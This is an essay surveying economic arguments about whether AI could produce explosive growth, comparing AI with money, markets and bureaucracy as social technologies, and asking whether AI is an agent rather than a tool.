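The total stays below 200 years, however many doublings are added. At year 200 the equation gives infinite output, and the growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the number of years left. An economy growing at 2 percent is therefore 50 years from that point. Growth passes 30 percent only in the last few years, so most of the two centuries would not look very unusual.

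Nobody thinks output can become infinite. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Such an equation can describe a process well for a long time and still fail once something it leaves out, such as energy or the time people need to adopt an invention, becomes important.

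Roodman fitted a more flexible version that allowed for random shocks such as plagues and wars. Its median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. The curve fits the long record closely except in the two periods that matter most for AI. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and output since 1990 has been lower. The earlier misses suggest that the Industrial Revolution was at least partly a break with the past, as Hanson's reading implies.

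Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, argues that either reading makes another large increase in growth plausible, although separate eras would give somewhat weaker support. But we can't learn from either pattern what would cause the next increase.

### How people and ideas fed each other

The usual explanation for continuous acceleration is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The loop gets stronger over time because ideas can be shared without being used up. For example, many farmers can use the same plough design at once.

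Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of technology and the other inputs, such as workers and machines, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double both. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, people have four times as much to invest, so technology and the other inputs each grow from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology stayed fixed, output would double each generation.

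Kremer found some evidence for the loop in five regions that had little or no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Still, as Davidson points out, population may not be the cause. Eurasia, for instance, seems to have started with more domesticable plants and animals than Australia.

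The loop broke around 1880, when parents in the industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Until then, higher output had generally meant more surviving children. New ideas still raised output, but the gains made people richer instead of more numerous. Growth in output per person in the leading economies then settled at about 2 percent a year, roughly what the theory predicts for an economy whose workforce no longer grows in step with its output.

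Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems and robots could do any job as well as a person and more cheaply, companies could spend their profits on more of them. The new systems would produce more goods, do more research and generate the profits to buy still more systems. Output would again increase the supply of labour, as it did before 1880, except that the additional workers would be machines. Electricity and computers never had this effect because people still had to operate the machines, so a company that kept buying laptops would soon have run out of people to use them.

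Davidson concludes from several economic models that explosive growth would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use. AI that only wrote software or answered customers' questions would not be enough. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of developing sufficiently capable AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, so the chance of both is more than 10 percent. Progress in AI since then has made the first estimate look low. The second depends more on economics than on AI, and better models have done less to settle it.

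Davidson finds that in models with realistic numbers, the loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. The United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. A human workforce cannot keep that up for long, but a workforce of machines might if companies could double its size much more often than every 13 years.

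### Substituting away from land

Another argument for the growth view concerns what limited production before the Industrial Revolution. In an article for the Hoover Institution, the economist Jón Steinsson describes research with Paul Bouscasse and Emi Nakamura on English productivity from 1250 to 1870. They found no growth before 1600, growth of about 3 percent a decade after that, and 4 percent a decade between 1760 and 1860. This acceleration seems too small to explain so large a change in the economy.

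Land may explain the rest. Before industrialization, England depended on land for nearly everything, including food, wood for heat, hay for horses and wool for clothes. Because the amount of land was fixed, additional workers had to share the same fields, and each produced less. Coal loosened this constraint because a mine takes up little land, and steam engines burning coal could do work that had once required forests and pastures.

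Land rents are the best evidence that the land constraint loosened. Population and the stock of buildings and machines grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher, but rents hardly rose. The timing also fits the view that coal loosened the constraint. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being near a coalfield made European cities grow faster, but only after 1750.

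Labour now limits growth much as land did before the Industrial Revolution. Companies can build more factories and computers but not more workers, and machines add little without enough people to run them. If AI can replace workers as coal replaced wood, the economy could grow without waiting for the population to grow. The earlier adoption of farming, by contrast, raised output enormously but left people as dependent on land as ever.

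One weakness of the comparison is that labour has far more uses than land had. A nurse, an electrician and a judge do very different things, and a technology that replaces one may be useless for the others. If companies were rapidly replacing workers, one would also expect workers' share of national income to fall, but it has not fallen much in the 2020s. A more revealing figure would be the share of human labour in what goes into AI itself, including making chips, building data centres and generating power. If that share became very small while AI grew to a large part of the economy, the parallel with land would be much stronger. Nobody seems to have estimated it carefully.

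### Poor data and a steady century

The data on long-run growth are much less reliable than the curves fitted to them suggest. Roodman quotes one widely used population history, in which the compilers wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of output before 1500 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a constant, so they contain little independent information about the economy. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument.

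This seriously weakens the case for a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years, and for any date derived from it. Growth is still much faster now than it used to be. If incomes had grown by 2 percent a year for the thousand years before 1870, the average income in 870 would have been about one 400-millionth of the average in 1870, which is too little for anyone to survive on.

Steady growth in rich countries is a stronger objection. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk, one participant points out that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for more than a century. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, the participant notes, yet their effects are almost impossible to find on a chart of that growth. Economists in the survey that Davidson consulted all thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow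 by less than 5 percent a year up to 2100.

Davidson replies that steady growth depended on a rapid increase in the number of researchers, which cannot last as population growth slows. Without advanced AI, growth is therefore more likely to decline than to stay at 2 percent. Most theories that predict perfectly steady growth also work only if one parameter has exactly the right value, and nothing in the theories explains why it should. A century of steady growth is good evidence that very important inventions need not speed up growth, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could replace workers in general, because none existed during that century.

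### Clancy's measure of the Industrial Revolution

In July 2026 the economist Matt Clancy questioned how large an acceleration the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for. English output per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year before it and about 1.02 percent a year afterwards. That is nearly a fifteenfold increase, and the same multiple of today's 2 percent growth would be close to 30 percent a year. But the rise was only about one percentage point, which was small compared with how much English growth varied from year to year at the time.

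Clancy therefore measured the acceleration against how much growth typically varied from year to year. In a hypothetical economy where growth typically swings by 5 percentage points, a rise of 1 point is a fifth of a typical swing. Where the typical swing is 4 points, the equivalent rise would be 0.8 points. Using the real figures, Clancy found that an acceleration equivalent to that of the Industrial Revolution would bring growth today to about 2.8 percent a year.

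The result depends heavily on what "equal" means, as a comparison starting from 2 percent shows.

| What stays the same as in the Industrial Revolution | Growth per person today after an equal acceleration |
|---|---|
| The ratio of new growth to old | About 29% |
| The number of percentage points added | About 3% |
| The size of the rise compared with yearly variation (Clancy) | About 2.8% |

The ratio is especially sensitive to small errors in the old growth rate because that rate was so close to zero. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) uses longer periods and estimates growth of 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870. The ratio is then less than four, and applying it to today's growth rate gives about 7 percent a year instead of 29. The other two methods are much less sensitive to such errors.

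Clancy's analysis is a good answer to the argument that growth rose fifteenfold once and could therefore do so again. That argument relies on the one measure that makes the earlier rise look dramatic, and anyone who uses that measure has to explain why it is the right one.

The variability of English growth has little bearing on the argument from mechanism. Davidson argues that growth would speed up if companies could turn output into more labour, and that the rate would then depend on how quickly they could build AI systems and how much those systems produced. Davidson does not infer 30 percent growth from the size of the English acceleration.

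The loop of people and ideas produced only 1 percent growth per person in England, partly because a child takes some twenty years to become a worker, whereas a company can install a new computer in months. England's population also grew by about 45 percent in the second half of the eighteenth century, so much of the additional output went to feed additional people and did not raise output per person. If the new workers were machines, all of the additional output would count as output per person. The Industrial Revolution is thus a weak precedent for explosive growth, both because the acceleration was modest and because the loop ran under conditions that AI would change. To defend a forecast of 30 percent, one has to show that machines could take over almost all the work.

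### Weak links

Suppose that for every insurance claim, a worker needs an hour to fill in the forms and another hour to inspect the damage. A company with 100 workers, half on each task, settles 50 claims an hour. If an AI system then does the forms instantly and at no cost, all 100 workers can inspect damage, and the company settles 100 claims an hour. Making the AI even better at forms would not raise output any further, because inspection is now the bottleneck.

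The limit depends on how much of the work still needs people. If inspection had taken only a tenth of the original labour, output could have risen tenfold, and if it had taken a hundredth, a hundredfold. A bottleneck also limits the total rise in output more than its speed. An economy that doubled over three years would grow by 26 percent a year during that time, even if growth then returned to its old rate.

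Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, firms can replace one task with another to a small extent, which they express as an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 (zero would mean fixed proportions, as in the insurance example). If machines became infinitely productive at a set of tasks that now accounts for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by

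(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Doing the same for all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise it by just under a fifth.

These results are surprisingly small, partly because the formula assumes that displaced workers do not move to the tasks that still need people. On the same assumption, the insurance company would gain nothing, because the original 50 inspectors would still settle only 50 claims an hour. If the displaced office workers instead doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the same model would give a gain of nearly half, which is still far from explosive growth.

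Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might develop over several decades as new ideas allow more automation and automation produces more ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

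The fast case follows almost the same equation as above, with an exponent of 2.06 instead of 2. Starting from growth of 4.2 percent, output would reach infinity in 23 years under the equation alone. The full simulation takes about 40 years because weak links hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly every task. If people had to keep doing even 5 percent of the work, output would rise several times over, and growth would then fall to the slow rate at which people become more productive.

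The historical half of the work makes the acceleration in both cases more believable. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed. But the numbers are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each period. The lowest estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers is 3.6 percentage points a year, and halving the measured rate of automation reduces it to 0.1.

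Critics of the weak-links argument mostly dispute how long the links will last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Davidson adds that companies would have enormous incentives to remove any remaining bottleneck, and that a single country willing to do so might be enough. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, so rapid national change is possible, though China was largely adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere. Davidson thought it less likely than not that a bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but admitted having spent very little time on the question.

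*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the same idea to warn that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even though they delay its benefits. Nearly all the weak links have to be removed before growth can speed up much, but breaking one can be enough to cause great harm. An AI system that excelled only at programming would add little to national output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

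### "We Must Act Now"

Many economists now take seriously the possibility that AI could bring a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. On 13 July 2026, a group including sixteen Nobel laureates released Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. It warns that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The risks it lists include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. It calls for research and new institutions to steer AI in a direction that "complements humans". More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it at its release. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that nearly 2,000 people had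 signed, including some as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson.

The signatures are better evidence that economists want to prepare for such a change than that they expect it. The statement says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful and "could" transform the economy, and gives no growth forecast. Acemoglu signed it despite having predicted a gain of about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Korinek, another signatory, argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

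Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, disputes that claim about speed in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. McAfee agrees that AI is likely to transform the economy, but doubts that it will do so in an unprecedented way by 2030, and objects to building new controls before anyone knows its effects. Brynjolfsson's laboratory, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, tracks twelve economic indicators for signs of explosive growth. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reported no decisive evidence of a transformation as of 1 July 2026.

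## The view that AI is a social technology like money and markets

Some writers compare AI to inventions that changed how people deal with one another, such as money, markets, bureaucracy and print. They think these are a better guide to AI than coal, steam and electricity, which changed what people could produce. On this view, a large AI model is a new social technology because it condenses what millions of people have written into a form that others can use.

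The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made the best-known case for this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They write more about prices than money, but money has an unusually long written record, which shows what such a system makes possible and how it can go wrong.

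### What money does

Money has three functions. It is a means of exchange, which people accept because they expect to pass it on. It is a unit of account, in which they state prices and debts. It is also a store of value, which they can keep and spend later.

Without a unit of account, traders need a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods. That is n(n − 1)/2 rates for n goods, or 4,950 for 100 goods. If everyone states prices in a single unit, 100 prices are enough. The unit need not be a coin. *What is Money?* (Innes, 1913) gives the example of eighteenth-century Hamburg, where no coin corresponded to the unit of account, the thaler, so the exchange regularly posted a list of what the coins in circulation were worth in thalers.

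### Whether money began with barter or with debt

Economists have traditionally explained money as an improvement on barter. *On the Origins of Money*, by the Austrian economist Menger, gave a careful version of this account in 1892. Suppose A wants something that B owns, B wants something of C's, and C wants something of A's. No two of them can trade directly. But some goods are easier to sell than others. A man who brings astronomical instruments to market may do well to swap them for cattle he does not need, because many more people will accept cattle. The shrewdest traders do this first and others copy them, which makes the popular goods even easier to sell. Gold and silver eventually became money because they were durable, divisible, easy to carry for their value and wanted almost everywhere. In Menger's account, nobody planned this process, and governments later improved money by minting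 coins but did not create it.

Innes thought the story's first step was wrong. A baker who wants meat can trade with a butcher who already has enough bread, because the butcher can accept a promise of bread and pass it to someone else. On this view, a sale is an exchange of goods for a credit. Innes also disputed Adam Smith's claim that Newfoundland fishermen used dried cod as money. He said they sold their cod to traders at a price in pounds, shillings and pence, received a credit in the traders' books and used it to pay for supplies. If cod had been the money, the traders would have been buying cod with cod. The anthropologist David Graeber brought the debt account of money to a wide audience in 2011 with his book *Debt*.

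The written evidence supports Innes on the order of events in Mesopotamia. *Attitudes to Cryptocurrencies* reports that Sumerians were recording debts on clay tablets by about 2500 BC, nearly two thousand years before the first coins. Hudson (2018), in *Origins of Money and Interest*, explains that credit came naturally to farming societies because people needed goods between planting and harvest, when they had nothing to pay with.

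Whether barter ever gave rise to money is harder to establish. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that nobody had described a pure barter economy, let alone one from which money emerged. A 2016 article for FEE, an American free-market organisation, argues that a lack of records is not evidence against Smith. Econlib (2012) adds that Graeber makes Humphrey sound more certain than she was, since she also discusses "delayed barter", which is both barter and debt because one side hands over its goods later. Ganev (2025), in *Has the barter theory of the origins of money been rejected?*, argues that anthropologists have refuted only a narrow version of the theory, in which calculating individuals trade in fully developed markets.

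Some physical evidence also supports Menger. *The origins of money* (Kuijpers and Popa, 2021) studied 5,028 bronze rings, rib-shaped bars and axe blades from prehistoric Central Europe. To a person holding them, 70.3 percent of the rings would have felt as heavy as one weighing 195.5 grams. Rings that uniform could have served as money without anyone weighing them, although their weight alone does not prove that people used them that way.

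Money in Mesopotamia therefore more likely began with debt and accounting, though commodity money may have arisen separately elsewhere. In Menger's theory, money begins with nobody in charge, but the Mesopotamian accounts belonged to the largest institutions of their day. Large AI models are closer to the Mesopotamian case because a few companies own them.

### Four steps in the history of money

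Each major change in money widened the circle of people who could deal with one another, and also exposed them to a new risk.

| Step | Who could now cooperate | Who gained power | New kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamian accounts, by about 2500 BC | Palaces and temples with workers, farmers and merchants | The institutions that kept the accounts | Debts that farmers could never repay |
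| Coinage, about 600 BC | Buyers and sellers with no account or shared history | Rulers who issued the coins | Rulers changing what a coin was worth |
| Paper money, China, eleventh century | People across a whole territory, without moving metal | Governments and banks that printed it | Printing too much |
| Bills of exchange, medieval Europe | Merchants in different cities and currencies | Bankers with partners abroad | One default causing others |

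Hudson's *The Archaeology of Money* describes how Mesopotamian palaces and temples set a unit of silver equal in value to a month's ration of barley. Clerks could then add up barley, wool, rents and debts in one account, even if no silver changed hands. The palaces and temples also consigned handicrafts to merchants for distant trade and leased out land, workshops and ale houses. But farmers still owed their written debts after a bad harvest, and many fell hopelessly behind. According to *How Interest Rates Were Set, 2500 BC*, rulers between 2400 and 1700 BC responded with "Clean Slate" proclamations, which cancelled farm debts but not merchants' debts.

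Coins removed a different obstacle, which was that traders who paid in raw silver had to weigh it and test its purity at each sale. *An enquiry concerning the nature of conceptual categories* explains that a stamp replaced these checks with the issuer's guarantee. Even so, Carthage and Rome adopted coinage more slowly than the eastern Mediterranean. Albarède, Blichert-Toft and colleagues (2020) write in *From commodity to money* that the reasons are still unclear.

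Paper money appeared in Sichuan, where coins were made of heavy iron. Merchants circulated paper receipts for deposits, and the Chinese government took over the business in the 1020s. Paper was easier to carry, but its value depended on the issuer not printing too much of it. In France in 1720, the Scottish financier John Law had his bank print notes to support the price of shares in his trading company. Holders rushed to exchange their notes for coin, but the bank did not have enough, and the system collapsed within the year.

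Bills of exchange let merchants settle debts at a distance. A Newfoundland trader who owed a fisherman money at the end of the season could give him a draft, an order to a firm in England or France to pay the sum. The fisherman then crossed the Atlantic with paper instead of silver. But if the firm had failed by the time he arrived, he might be unable to pay his own creditors, who had never heard of the firm.

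### How Charles V failed to fix the French coinage

Coins in medieval France had no value marked on them. People kept accounts in livres, sous and deniers, and the king announced how many of these each coin was worth. When he needed money, he could lower the value of coins already in circulation and issue new ones. If a merchant had accepted 100 royal coins at 12 deniers each and the king then cut their value to 9 deniers, the merchant could pay only 900 deniers of tax with them instead of 1,200. Innes regards this as a form of taxation, which people tolerated unless a king used it too often.

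The French kings Philip the Fair and John the Good constantly changed the value of their coins to pay for their wars. Eventually so many decrees were in force that only an expert could tell what a given coin was worth, and market values sometimes changed daily. Prices rose, and people called for the "strong money" they associated with Louis IX, who had died in 1270. The scholar Nicole Oresme taught that the remedy was a stable coinage, rated not far above the value of its metal.

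Charles V, Oresme's pupil in finance, tried to put this into practice in the 1360s and 1370s. He lowered the official price of silver and the face value of coins relative to the silver in them. But the market price of silver stayed high, so the metal in a coin was now worth more than its face value, and the coins disappeared from circulation. Charles sent his own and his subjects' silver plate to the mint, and persuaded the pope to excommunicate neighbouring princes who imitated his coins. He kept trying throughout his sixteen-year reign. His successors gave up when he died, and the public celebrated.

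Innes takes such episodes as proof that money never depended on metal. The economist Keynes (1914), reviewing the work, thought its strength lay in its history rather than its theory, and this case supports that judgment. The unit of account was separate from the coins, but Charles failed because he could not make people act on the official values he set when a coin was always worth at least the price of its silver.

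### How a price condenses knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) explained why markets can coordinate people without such decrees. Much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle. He argued that no central office could collect all this, because statisticians have to lump unlike things together and so lose the details that matter to a particular decision.

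His example is tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The people who use tin do not need to know which happened, only that it now costs more, and each will use less of it where that is easiest. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the adjustment spreads to people who have never bought tin.

In a hypothetical example, three firms use 10 tonnes of tin each, and a mine closure cuts the supply from 30 tonnes to 20.

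| Firm | Extra cost of doing without tin, per tonne |
|---|---|
| Cannery, which can switch to glass jars | £200 |
| Maker of bearings | £900 |
| Maker of solder | £3,000 |

The firms bid against one another for what is left. Once the price rises by more than £200 a tonne, the cannery saves money by switching to glass, and the other two get the remaining 20 tonnes. The shortage costs £2,000, the smallest amount possible. To reach the same result, a planner would have had to find out all three costs from firms that each had a reason to exaggerate.

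Hayek stressed that nobody designed this system and that it works less well when prices are slow to change. A price also leaves out any cost that neither buyer nor seller has to pay. If smelting tin pollutes a river, the price of tin will not reflect the damage unless a government taxes the pollution or makes the smelter pay for the damage.

### Why a large model might belong in the same family

Farrell and colleagues see the same kind of compression in large AI models. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. The result is a "lossy" statistical summary of the text, meaning that nobody could reconstruct all the original documents from it. The table compares AI models, as they describe them, with the older systems.

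| System | What people put in | What comes out | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Local knowledge and wants | Prices | Costs that fall on outsiders |
| Bureaucracy | Details of people's lives | Categories and statistics | Cases that fit no category |
| Election | Opinions | A winner | The reasons behind each vote |
| Large AI model | Text, images and ratings of its answers | New text and images | Whatever was rare in the data |

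Like a library catalogue, a large model organises what others have written, but it can also rework that material, for example by turning a legal argument into plain English. According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training, though the chatbot's personality makes those people hard to notice.

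The writer William Cullerne Bown objects that large models are cultural technologies, like print, but not social ones, because a market produces a single number and an election produces a single winner. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) replies that bureaucracies produce systems of classification, which people use for many purposes, much as they use language models.

That answers the point about single numbers, but a model differs from a price in a bigger way. A tin buyer who pays too much loses money, and each purchase helps to move the price. Most of the people whose writing goes into a model never meant to coordinate with anyone, and nothing happens to them if the model uses their words badly. Developers also update the largest models only at long intervals. A model's answer coordinates people only once an employer, a court or a ministry starts to rely on it.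 In this respect large models are much more like print and official records than like markets.

### Neither normal nor superhuman

Farrell's essay describes the dispute between the normal-technology view and forecasts such as *AI 2027* as one about "speed and shoggoths". Speed refers to how soon AI will change society. Shoggoths are monsters in H.P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their masters, and some AI engineers use the name for whatever may lie behind a chatbot's polite manner.

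Following a 2010 essay by Shalizi, Farrell argues that the "Singularity", the moment when technology escapes human understanding and control, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. He therefore thinks both sides are wrong about when the great break happens. In his view, people already live among vast impersonal systems that can ruin them, such as markets and bureaucracies. He compares these systems to shoggoths, the monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and considers language models a new example.

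He agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will spread slowly, and says it is much easier to reach his position from theirs than from *AI 2027*. But he complains that they have few specific ideas about what AI will do to society. He also puts more weight on politics than they do. In his view, change is slow because people fight over who will benefit from it, so the outcome of those fights matters at least as much as their length.

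In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future. Their more detailed approach suggests where to look for effects, but it cannot easily be wrong about dates or growth rates, which makes it difficult to test against its rivals.

### What gets lost, and who gains

They use the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago as an example of how a summary can shift money and power. Merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that distant buyers could order it without inspecting it. Suppose the top grade allows 2 percent dirt and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sells for 90 cents. The owner of a grain elevator, a large storage building, buys 1,000 bushels with no dirt and 1,000 bushels with 4 percent. The mixture contains 2 percent dirt, so all 2,000 bushels count as top grade.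 The owner paid $1,900 and can sell the lot for $2,000.

The grades ignored differences within each category of wheat, and the elevator owners could profit from that. Farmers felt cheated, though nobody had lied about the wheat, and they struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble with AI, possibly worse, because a model's internal categories may not match any idea people have a word for.

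Errors in a summary can also be catastrophic. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Chinese leaders still struggle to find out what is happening at lower levels of government. When they began judging provincial officials by economic growth, the officials manipulated the growth figures. AI-written reports might help, but officials could respond by shaping the documents the AI reads.

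Farrell and Shalizi doubt, for the same reason, that AI could replace a bureaucracy. In the 1930s an American agency, the Work Projects Administration, had to balance reviving the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation could settle how much of one goal to give up for the other, and officials at every level had to keep adjusting the balance. Farrell and Shalizi do see more modest uses for AI. For example, language models are good at translating between the different terms that branches of the American armed forces use for the same things. Even this has a risk, since some of the terms differ because the branches work differently.

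Their warning about rare cases is plausible, because a model trained to do well on average may do badly on an unusual request without showing it. The warning is less convincing as a general limit on what AI can discover, since systems that could only repeat common patterns probably couldn't do as much AI research as they do now.

Writers and publishers need each other, but each side wants the other's contribution cheaply. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to intensify this old conflict because a few companies own them and can process nearly everything that others have written. They point out that earlier social technologies became safer only after people built other institutions around them, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. Building those institutions took sustained political effort. Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies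 using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

### The hardest case: AI that acts

Unlike a price, an AI agent carries out tasks in pursuit of a goal. The 2025 article mostly set this difference aside. It accepted that an artificial system could in principle act on the world and revise its beliefs as people do, but said that all such systems were still very far from human abilities, and that making language models larger would not close the gap. That assessment has dated quickly, because agents built on language models now finish long tasks on their own.

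Part of the reply still holds. People have long treated impersonal systems as if they had minds, as when they speak of what "the market" wants, so the fact that a chatbot talks like a person is weak evidence that it has desires. Shalizi adds that markets and bureaucracies tend relentlessly to expand, although nobody would say they intend to. Farrell and Shalizi argue that any AI, even one approaching general human ability, would rely on incomplete summaries. An agent that orders medicine for a hospital can make a disastrous choice if the stock records are wrong, however capable it is.

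But the reply does not remove the difference between condensing knowledge and acting on it. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises and a manager at a cannery decides to switch to glass. An AI agent with authority to buy could notice the price, compare suppliers and place the order. Whether the agent has intentions in any deeper sense would make little difference to the glassmaker. It would be doing the manager's job, which Hayek left to people.

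A company may be a better precedent for such an agent than a price. Companies are social technologies too, and they pursue goals, sign contracts and sometimes do great harm without having minds of their own. But they act through employees, who can object, resign or tell a newspaper. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, predicted in 2025 that executives would soon command as many as millions of AI agents that obey in unison. Farrell and Shalizi think he misunderstands how organisations work, because so much of their coordination comes from people adjusting to one another rather than from orders. They may be right that such an organisation would run badly, but it could still be dangerous, because its leader could use the agents to do things that human employees would refuse to do.

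## The view that AI breaks the pattern because it is not a tool

For more than three million years, tools have given people abilities that their bodies lacked, and people have decided how to use the tools. Some writers argue that AI ends this arrangement. If an AI system can work out its own steps and make its own decisions, lessons from coal, electricity or money may not apply to it, because people decided how those were used.

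### Tools as extensions of people

Tools have long extended human abilities. Sharp stone flakes cut hide that was too tough for teeth. Later, levers multiplied strength, lenses sharpened sight, and tally marks and writing preserved what people would have forgotten. In a 1964 book, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan called such inventions "extensions of man". To use any of them, a person still had to want a result, choose a tool and judge whether it had worked.

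Tools and skills also built on one another. Hand axes appeared about 1.8 million years ago, and the maker had to keep a finished shape in mind while striking flakes from both sides of a stone. Much later, toolmakers learned to prepare a block so that one last blow would knock off a flake of the intended shape. Fixing that flake to a wooden shaft took further skills, such as making glue from tar or resin. Nobody could have invented all of this in one lifetime. Each generation learned from the one before and added a little, a process that the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared to a ratchet because the gains seldom slip back.

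Technologies can regress if the people who hold the skills disappear. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, the islanders had far simpler tools than people on the mainland. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that such a small population had too few expert toolmakers to learn from, though other researchers dispute this.

In the Industrial Revolution, machines began to help make better machines. In 1774 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate way of boring cannon, and he soon adapted it to bore cylinders for James Watt's steam engine. Earlier cylinders were so uneven that steam leaked past the piston. Wilkinson then installed one of Watt's engines to blow air into his furnaces, so better boring led to better engines, which helped to make more iron. This resembles a technology improving itself, but each advance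 required a person to notice a problem and think of a remedy.

### The argument and its premises

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known statement of the view in *Nexus* (2024). He argues that people decided how to use earlier inventions, since a printing press cannot choose which book to print and a bomb cannot choose which city to hit. "AI isn't a tool—it's an agent", he writes, because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself.

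The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The lessons of earlier technologies depend on people having remained the users.
2. Advanced AI can set its own steps and make decisions without a person.
3. Those lessons may therefore not hold for advanced AI.

The first premise is true of some lessons but not others. Factories waited decades for the full gains from electricity partly because managers had to learn a new way of running them, and an AI that reorganised the work itself could shorten that wait. But concrete takes just as long to set whether a person or an AI designed the building. Anyone who thinks AI breaks the whole pattern has to check each lesson separately.

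The second premise is about steps and decisions, not goals. Today's AI agents choose steps, but people nearly always choose the goal. Their choice of goal settles less when the goal is vague. An agent told to cut shipping costs has little to decide about what its employer wants, but one told to make the company more profitable may have to decide whether to raise prices or recommend dismissing staff.

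### A thermostat, an ox and a company

The line between a tool and an agent is not obvious, because many things act without supervision. Kenton and colleagues proposed a useful test in *Discovering Agents* (2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently.

A thermostat fails the test, even though it can control a building's temperature for years without anyone touching it. If an electrician wires one wrongly, so that its signal for heat switches on the air conditioning, it will make a cold room colder. It will keep sending the same signal as the temperature drops, because it can't detect that its only response isn't working.

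A draught animal counts as an agent. An ox that finds its usual path flooded will look for another way round, and it wants things such as food and rest. Farmers have worked with oxen for several thousand years, so AI is not the first agent that people have put to work. People controlled these animals with harnesses, selective breeding and law. Under early Roman law, the owner of an animal that caused damage had to pay for the damage or hand over the animal. But oxen could not take over the farmer's own work, such as planning next year's crops or breeding better oxen.

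A business corporation can do the equivalent. It can change its products, replace its managers and outlive its founders. The East India Company received a charter in 1600 to trade, and two centuries later it ruled much of India with an army of about 250,000. The British Parliament began regulating the company's rule in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858. Throughout that time, however, the company could act only through the people who worked for it.

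| | Acts unattended | Finds another way when the usual one fails | Needs no people inside it | Can design its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ox | For short periods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corporation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through its staff |
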